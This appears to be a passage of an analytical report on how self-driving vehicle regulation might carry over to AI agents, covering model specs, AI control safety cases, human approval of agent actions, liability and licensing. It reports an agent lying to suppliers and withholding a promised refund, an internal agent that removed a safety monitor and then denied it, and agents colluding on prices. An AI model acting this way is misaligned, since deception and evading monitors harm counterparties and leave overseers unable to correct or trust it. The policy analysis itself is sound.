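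Independent researchers have also found inconsistencies. *SpecEval* (Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in their developers' own documents, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20% between developers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Jifan Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 leading models scenarios in which two values conflicted. The models' responses differed substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios, and these disagreements often pointed to a contradiction or gap in the spec. Some failures therefore come from the document, as when two drivers read a traffic rule differently.

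Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in a simulated vending-machine business, reported in February 2026 on an experiment similar to the cost-cutting example. The company instructed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them, and it promised a customer a refund that it never paid. It showed signs of recognising that it was in a simulation, so it might have treated a real supplier better. Under a hard rule in OpenAI's new Spec, a model in this situation must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise.

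In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents inside the company had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI accepts that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. It gives several reasons, including that training can't cover every situation and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. A car that has learned to drive from data has the same weakness, but it meets a much smaller range of new situations.

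### Agents that obey the law

If developers can't write rules for every task, agents could follow existing laws. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions, even when the user orders them. It also argues that the law should give agents legal duties without making them legal persons with rights.

Their main worry is an agent that is completely loyal to its user. An employee whose boss orders her to destroy tax records may refuse because she thinks it is wrong or fears prosecution. An agent that just does what its user wants has neither reason to refuse. The danger is greatest in government, where an official who wants to break the law currently needs the help of many people, some of whom will refuse. Law also has more democratic legitimacy than a company's own ethics, so this proposal partly answers the German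 objection to letting manufacturers decide.

Road law shows how difficult it could be to make AI agents follow the law. Programmers disagreed widely about how to count speeding violations, even though speed limits are far clearer than the law on misleading statements in negotiations. Human institutions also rely on some tolerance for rule-breaking. A prosecutor can choose not to charge a driver who mounts the kerb to let an ambulance pass, but an agent that obeys every rule literally may leave the ambulance waiting. In a country with unjust laws, law-following agents would help enforce them more thoroughly than reluctant officials would.

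Mowshowitz criticised a related change in the 2026 Spec. When OpenAI explains the purpose of its hard rules, it now puts more emphasis on preventing legal violations and the exposure of private information, and less on preventing physical harm and protecting the chain of command. Legality is also a low standard for much of an agent's work, since cancelling the refrigerator contract may be lawful and still make somebody ill.

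These objections are stronger against complete obedience to the law than against a minimum standard. An agent could refuse clear violations, such as destroying records that the firm must keep, and ask a person when the law is uncertain. OpenAI's 2025 Spec barred the model from acting as an enforcer of laws or morality, for example by reporting its user to the authorities, but an agent can decline to break the law without doing that.

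European regulators have not required even this much. Chan notes that the EU code doesn't list failure to follow the law as a systemic risk, so developers that sign the code probably don't have to assess or reduce that risk.

### Safety cases for AI models

*Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) divides arguments for an advanced AI system's safety into four kinds. A developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy despite being capable of serious harm, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe.

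These arguments work less well for some ordinary harms than for others. The cost-cutting agent can send email, so it can mislead a supplier. Arguing that it is trustworthy would require evidence that it follows its developer's document, and 87% compliance in simple conversations isn't nearly enough. Control is the most promising argument. The firm could withhold permission to delete files, prevent the agent from cancelling contracts above a set limit, and have other software check its outgoing messages for claims that the firm's files don't support.

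*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) gives an argument of this kind for a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak sensitive data. Testers make a version of the agent that tries as hard as it can to leak the data past the company's safeguards. The developer then has to show that the testers made full use of the model's abilities, that the safeguards work as well in real use as in the test, and that its estimate of the remaining risk leaves a margin for error.

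This is more demanding than asking whether the agent usually behaves well, because it assumes that the agent is trying to cause harm. It is possible only because the sketch covers one company, one deployment and one defined kind of harm, which together limit its scope as an ODD would. A safety case for an agent that any customer may use for any purpose would have to cover harms that nobody has listed. The Nimrod review showed that assessors can miss the crucial hazards even in a single type of aircraft.

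### Which parts would carry over

Publishing a specification and checking behaviour against it probably carries over best to AI agents, because it doesn't need a fixed domain. Outsiders can also put the same question to a model thousands of times, whereas they can't put a car through the same situation at a junction that often. Chan proposes that developers report test results for every behaviour in their specs, monitor compliance after release and describe significant violations. A law could require this, but Chan warns that companies might then make their specs vaguer or leave out whatever their models do badly. A regulator would therefore have to set some minimum content for specs, and penalise misleading reports as Britain's duty of candour does.

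Testing after updates should carry over to AI agents too. The British advisers wanted the regulator to define which changes to a vehicle's performance need a new authorisation. Waymo's school bus failures began with a software release. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally produce behaviour that conflicts with its Model Spec, so an update that improves an agent's negotiating might also make it less honest.

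Prohibitions carry over to AI agents when software outside the model can enforce them, as with the ban on deleting records. The German ban on weighing personal characteristics might also work for particular tasks. If the food manufacturer asked the agent which employees to make redundant, it could remove ages from the files, though the agent might still infer them from the year each employee left school.

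The practice of stopping safely only partly carries over to AI agents. The 2025 Spec told the model to do nothing if two of its hard rules conflicted, which resembles a car's minimal risk condition. Doing nothing is usually safe before a task begins, but stopping halfway can cause harm, for example if the agent has cancelled a maintenance contract and not yet signed a new one. The Spec addressed this problem by telling the model to plan for sudden shutdowns, for example by making a backup before an irreversible step.

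The professional standard, numerical tests and full safety cases seem to transfer only to narrow uses. A regulator could judge an agent that only prepares tax returns against a competent accountant, test it on thousands of past returns and examine one set of safeguards. Passing would be very weak evidence of how the same model would behave when negotiating with suppliers, so it would not justify approving the model for general use, just as a motorway test would not justify approving a car for city streets.

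A complete code of conduct fails for agents even more clearly than for cars, because in both cases nobody can list every situation. Comparing their overall safety with that of humans also fails, at least for now, because there is no common unit like the mile and no reliable count of the harm that people do in the same jobs. Relying mainly on correction after harm, as NHTSA does, would work for failures that customers notice and complain about, but it would poorly protect people outside the transaction and those who never learn that an agent has misled them.

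## Supervising AI agents and answering for what they do

Under British law, the user-in-charge of a self-driving car isn't to blame for how it drives, and a named company is responsible instead. Both rules seem attractive for AI agents, because users often can't follow what an agent is doing and may not know who built it. But a person who approves an agent's actions often has more to judge than a driver taking the wheel, and several companies may share control of the agent.

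### A request for approval

The closest equivalent of a transition demand is an agent's request for approval. Suppose the cost-cutting agent asks the food manufacturer's manager before it cancels the refrigerator maintenance contract. She answers the question and the agent carries on, so her job is more like that of a robotaxi's remote assistant than that of a user-in-charge, who takes over the driving. The three British conditions for a transition demand are still a useful test.

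The first condition is a clear signal. A car needs an alert that people will hear or feel, whereas an agent's message is easy to notice but may leave out what matters. The manager can't tell from "Cancel contract 4471?" that the food is at risk. She needs to know that the contract covers the refrigerators and that the agent hasn't arranged a replacement. The agent usually writes the request itself, so if it has misunderstood the contract, it will probably misdescribe it too. Separate software could add facts that don't depend on the agent's account, such as the sum involved, the recipient and whether anyone can undo the action.

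The second condition is enough time to understand the situation. This is easier to provide with agents than with cars, because most contracts can wait a few days. But the manager may need that time to read the contract and call an engineer. Bryan Reimer of MIT suggested to the Law Commissions that the time a driver needs depends on what the law lets them do while the car drives itself. Similarly, a manager who has spent the morning on payroll must first work out what the agent was trying to achieve.

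The third condition is that the system reduces the risk if nobody responds. An agent can do this by treating silence as a refusal, leaving the contract in place and reporting that the task is unfinished. If the contract renews at midnight, the firm loses £30,000, but it can recover from that more easily than from a batch of unsafe food.

A request for approval can therefore meet all three conditions when one agent asks a well-informed person a few questions.

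### Too many questions and too little expertise

Anthropic says that people who use Claude Code, its agent for writing software, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If an agent asked for approval every two minutes during those hours, its user would get 600 requests a week and, at 30 seconds each, would need five hours to answer them. Someone running ten such agents at once would need 50 hours a week to answer all the requests.

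Most of the requests would also be harmless. If 1 in 200 is a mistake, the supervisor approves about 199 requests for every one she should refuse. She is then likely to stop paying close attention, like a Level 2 driver whose car rarely makes a mistake. The Law Commission, which helped design Britain's scheme for automated driving, calls this automation complacency in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025).

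Aviation regulators face the same question about numbers, because one person may soon oversee several drones. The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) recommends no upper limit on how many aircraft a remote pilot may handle, and leaves the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, to decide case by case when it authorises an operation. Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations* quotes the full report as saying that more respondents wanted a limit than didn't, but that most of those who wanted one didn't want a fixed number. Deciding case by case seems right for agents too, since one person might supervise fifty agents that sort invoices but only one that negotiates contracts. But no authority examines agents this way, so each firm sets its own number.

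An AI agent's speed makes it harder for a user to step in. A user who sees a car drifting towards a cyclist may still have time to brake, but an agent can send a hundred emails before anyone has read the first. Stopping the agent at that point prevents further emails but doesn't recall the ones it has already sent.

The hardest problem is that people often use an agent because they can't do the work themselves. A user-in-charge has a driving licence, but a shop owner who asks an agent to prepare her tax return may be unable to tell whether the return is good, however long she spends on it. Expertise doesn't entirely solve this. The Law Commission describes a doctor whose AI system diagnoses a tumour and recommends chemotherapy. If the system is better than doctors at reading such scans, the doctor might breach a duty to the patient by overruling it, but a doctor who never overrules it isn't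 checking its work.

### What people do when an agent asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some large-scale evidence on how people supervise agents, drawn from sessions of Claude Code and 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had connected to its models.

Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can let it proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions' experience switched off all approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.)

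Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure whether they catch the mistakes that matter. 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. The study doesn't report how many harmful actions users let through.

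Among the customers' agents, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. People were therefore least involved where a mistake would probably be hardest to spot. The true figures may be lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, which is probably the most useful finding for a regulator. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take four irreversible ones, few enough for a person to examine properly. But nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the work and often restore an earlier version. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so an agent that emails suppliers all day would have a much higher rate.

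Claude Code also stopped itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This resembles a car that detects the edge of its ODD, and it has the same weakness. A car that doesn't detect a siren won't issue a transition demand, and an agent that is wrongly sure a contract is redundant has no reason to ask about it. Anthropic accepts that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

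Anthropic concludes that governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants governments to focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and benefits if customers can run them with fewer pauses, but research on drivers' attention supports the same conclusion. The argument is much weaker for irreversible actions, where intervening afterwards is too late. If governments required approval only for those actions, people would get few enough requests to read them.

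### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

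These are sensible requirements for a system that ranks job applicants, because a recruiter can compare the ranking with the applications before rejecting anyone. But Article 14 expects a person to monitor the system, whereas the British test for a self-driving car is whether it is safe with nobody monitoring it. A supervisor who knows about automation bias still doesn't have time to check hundreds of actions an hour.

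Article 14 also covers only high-risk uses. Choosing which employees to dismiss is one of them, but buying packaging isn't, so Article 14 wouldn't cover most of the cost-cutting agent's work. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until as late as December 2027.

### Whether the supervisor should be immune

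In Britain, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the car's driving because an authority has decided that the car can drive safely without being watched. Nobody makes that decision for a general-purpose agent. If users were immune anyway, a firm could give an agent an aggressive target and full access to the firm's email, then deny responsibility for whatever the agent did.

The Law Commission did not extend the immunity to aviation. Under its 2026 recommendations, anyone who can intervene in a drone's flight remains its remote pilot, even if the aircraft flies itself and they step in only in exceptional cases. On a commercial passenger flight, the remote pilot would have the responsibilities of an aircraft's commander. Some people in the industry wanted a separate role of "flight supervisor". The Commission rejected this partly because it would be hard to distinguish a supervisor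 from a pilot, and partly because nobody yet has enough experience to define the role for every use.

The aviation rule would be harsh if applied to agents, because it would make a manager who could press "stop" answerable for emails she never saw. A remote pilot of a passenger aircraft would at least have a licence and work for a certified operator with procedures against fatigue. An office worker supervising ten agents without training would be a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures she had little control over. A fairer rule would hold employees responsible for actions they approved when the request clearly described them, and leave the companies responsible for everything else.

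If nobody can intervene in a flight, the Law Commission would broadly move the pilot's responsibilities to the operator, the organisation that runs the aircraft. For some of these flights, current law requires the operator to allocate tasks such as avoiding collisions. The Law Commission thought these tasks would be difficult to assign without a pilot, so it recommended requiring operators to use an aircraft designed to perform them. By analogy, a firm that switches off approvals for an AI agent should have to use software that enforces spending limits and blocks permanent deletion.

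If regulators one day allow aircraft to switch between piloted and autonomous flight, the Law Commission wants the rules to set out who is responsible before, during and after each switch. A Claude Code user can make a similar switch at any time by turning approvals off, and no law specifies how this affects the user's responsibility.

### Which company would answer for an agent

An authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) is easy to identify because it is the company that put the vehicle forward for authorisation. Nobody has to put an AI agent forward for authorisation, and at least three organisations may control how it behaves. For example, the food manufacturer's agent might be an application that a small software company built on a large developer's model.

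| | What it controls | What it can't easily see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The model's training and updates | The firm's contracts and the tools that others connect |
| Application builder | The agent's instructions, tools and approval requests | The model's training |
| Food manufacturer | The savings target, access to its files and who approves actions | How the model or the application works |

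The model maker, the application builder and the manufacturer could each be mainly responsible for a different failure. If the model lies to suppliers regardless of its instructions, the model maker is best placed to correct it. If the request to cancel the contract didn't mention refrigerators, the application builder should redesign it. If the manufacturer gave the agent permission to delete its accounts and kept no copy, the manufacturer should probably bear the loss.

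AI supply chains can be longer than this. The Law Commission describes a medical system for which one company trains the model, another prepares data, another adapts the model for diagnosis and another writes the surrounding software. A hospital then uses the system on patients. If the system makes an error, the hospital clearly owes the patients a duty of care but may have acted reasonably. The company that prepared the data may have caused the error, but it is unclear whether it owes the patients a duty. In another example, two competitors' agents agree on prices without either company knowing. Naming a responsible company for each agent wouldn't settle how to divide the blame between the companies.

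The application builder is probably the best candidate for an agent's ASDE, because it chooses the agent's purpose and tools. The model maker has more money and expertise, but it may know very little about how customers use its model. An ASDE must keep monitoring how its cars drive. Anthropic could not do the equivalent for its customers' agents, because it can't reliably link separate requests from a customer's software into one agent's session, and so can't follow what that agent does from start to finish.

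Making the builder responsible has two drawbacks. The builder may be a five-person company that couldn't pay for the damage from a serious failure, whereas an ASDE must show that it has enough money. The agent's behaviour may also change when the model maker releases an update, even if the builder changes nothing. A law could reduce the second problem by requiring model makers to warn builders about significant changes and keep the old version available while builders test the new one.

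The EU AI Act already contains a version of this solution. For high-risk systems, most duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Under Article 25, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes the provider of the resulting system. If the food manufacturer used its purchasing agent to decide whom to dismiss, it could therefore take on a developer's duties, perhaps without realising it.

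A developer that publicly releases a model's weights could still answer for what it published about the model and how it tested the model before release, but not for what people do with their copies. Responsibility for an agent's conduct would have to fall on whoever runs the agent or sells it as a product. This works if the responsible party is a known company, but not if it is an anonymous person who has removed the model's safeguards.

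A duty of candour is easier to transfer, because each company can report what it knows without anyone first deciding which of them controls the agent. It would also help with a gap in criminal law. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors, without any employee reading the messages, and learns that false statements make investors more likely to sign. Knowingly or recklessly misleading investors is a crime, but prosecutors might not be able to prove that the company knew about any particular statement or took an unreasonable risk. An offence modelled on Britain's, which doesn't require proof that the company meant to deceive, would cover what companies tell regulators about their agents. Lawmakers would have to extend it to cover what the agents tell investors or suppliers.

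### The law at the end of 2026

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a lawsuit over the invented offer, none of the three companies could simply blame the agent. They could still blame one another, because the law lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The supplier would also have to prove every other part of its claim, which may include that somebody meant to deceive it.

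The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does more for injured consumers. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it (Arnold & Porter, *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*), and it covers products that go on the market after that date. Claimants have to prove that a defect caused their damage, but not that anyone was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, so a claimant might be able to sue both the model maker and the application builder. If both are liable, the claimant can recover the full amount from either. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as its manufacturer.

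The directive also partly addresses the problem of open models. It doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects the software causes.

The directive would do little for the businesses in the cost-cutting example, because only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. Someone made ill by badly refrigerated food could claim against the food manufacturer, and possibly against the agent's makers if a defect in the agent caused the illness. The directive doesn't cover the packaging supplier's lost income. It also doesn't cover the manufacturer's deleted accounts, because it excludes data used for professional purposes.

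Britain is considering similar changes. The Law Commission's *Product Liability* (2025) describes the 1987 statute on defective products as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The Commission's consultation, which opened in October 2026, proposes treating software and AI systems as products, extending potential liability to online marketplaces, and letting courts presume a defect in exceptionally difficult cases. The final report is due in late 2027, according to the Law Commission's *Product liability*.

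Until then, most claims in England will depend on existing law. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement on the subject. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the statement is not legally binding. The taskforce considers English common law flexible enough to deal with harm from AI, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. Under its draft statement, a firm does not answer for an agent's mistakes as it does for an employee's negligence at work, because an AI system isn't a legal person. The firm can still be liable if an employee used the agent negligently, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*.

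Flexible law may still leave a victim with nothing. In the Law Commission's example, a household robot injures an infant, although its makers had tested it thoroughly and followed every standard. A court could well find that such harm was foreseeable, but if the makers took all reasonable precautions, they weren't negligent and would owe nothing on that basis. The Law Commission points out that the law already leaves some people harmed by others without compensation, so such a gap isn't automatically a flaw. However, AI agents have no equivalent to the rules for self-driving vehicles and aircraft. On British roads, an insurer will pay anyone injured by a listed self-driving vehicle, and aircraft operators or owners already pay passengers and people on the ground without proof of fault.

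One radical option in the Law Commission's paper is to make some AI systems legal persons that victims could sue. This would fill the gap only if the system had its own money, and developers could use it to shield themselves from claims. The paper doesn't recommend this option or propose any other reform.

Three American states regulate the largest model makers directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. This ban is a narrow version of Britain's duty of candour, with civil penalties instead of prison. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits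 from 2028 and is the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These state laws are mainly about disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. By comparison, NHTSA requires a report of an automated vehicle's crash if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. An agent could mislead thousands of suppliers without anyone having to report it under the California law. Application builders have no duty to report unless they are also large model developers.

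### Whether to license agents

A licensing system would require anyone who wants to run an agent to apply first, as a company must in Britain before it operates vehicles with no user-in-charge. The best argument for licensing is that an authority could act before anyone is harmed. This matters most for people like the packaging supplier, who wouldn't know they had a reason to sue. Licensing would also make each agent the responsibility of a company with enough money or insurance to pay claims.

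The main objection is that the authority wouldn't know what to examine, since good performance in one kind of work is weak evidence of good performance in another. Hundreds of thousands of businesses might need licences, and many would change their agents every few weeks. Large developers could afford the paperwork more easily than small competitors could. People who downloaded an open model for a criminal purpose wouldn't apply, though police could at least prosecute them for running it without a licence.

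Drone law offers a more practical model because it sorts flights by risk. In Britain, low-risk flights need no advance permission, riskier ones need authorisation based on a risk assessment, and remotely piloted passenger flights will need full certification. The Law Commission declined to move autonomous flights into the lowest category for now because it wanted the CAA to learn from approving individual operations before writing general requirements. A regulator of AI agents could start the same way, requiring no permission for agents that draft letters but requiring authorisation for those that move large sums or manage patients' medicines.

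Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) suggests another way to set the boundaries. It defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who only watches. A certificate could set the highest level at which an agent may run. This resembles SAE's scale for vehicles and has a similar weakness, because an agent that nominally works at the "approver" level may have a user who approves everything without reading it. An authority would need evidence of how people use the agent, such as how often they reject requests in which testers have planted mistakes.

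Licensing therefore seems worthwhile for a few dangerous uses but not for general-purpose agents. Even with that limit, the boundary between licensed and unlicensed uses would be harder to police than it is for drones, because a user can give a letter-writing agent access to a bank account in a minute, while an operator can't quickly turn a small drone into a passenger aircraft. A licence would have to cover the agent's tools and spending limits as well as its model, and the holder would have to apply again before adding a tool that could cause a new kind of harm.
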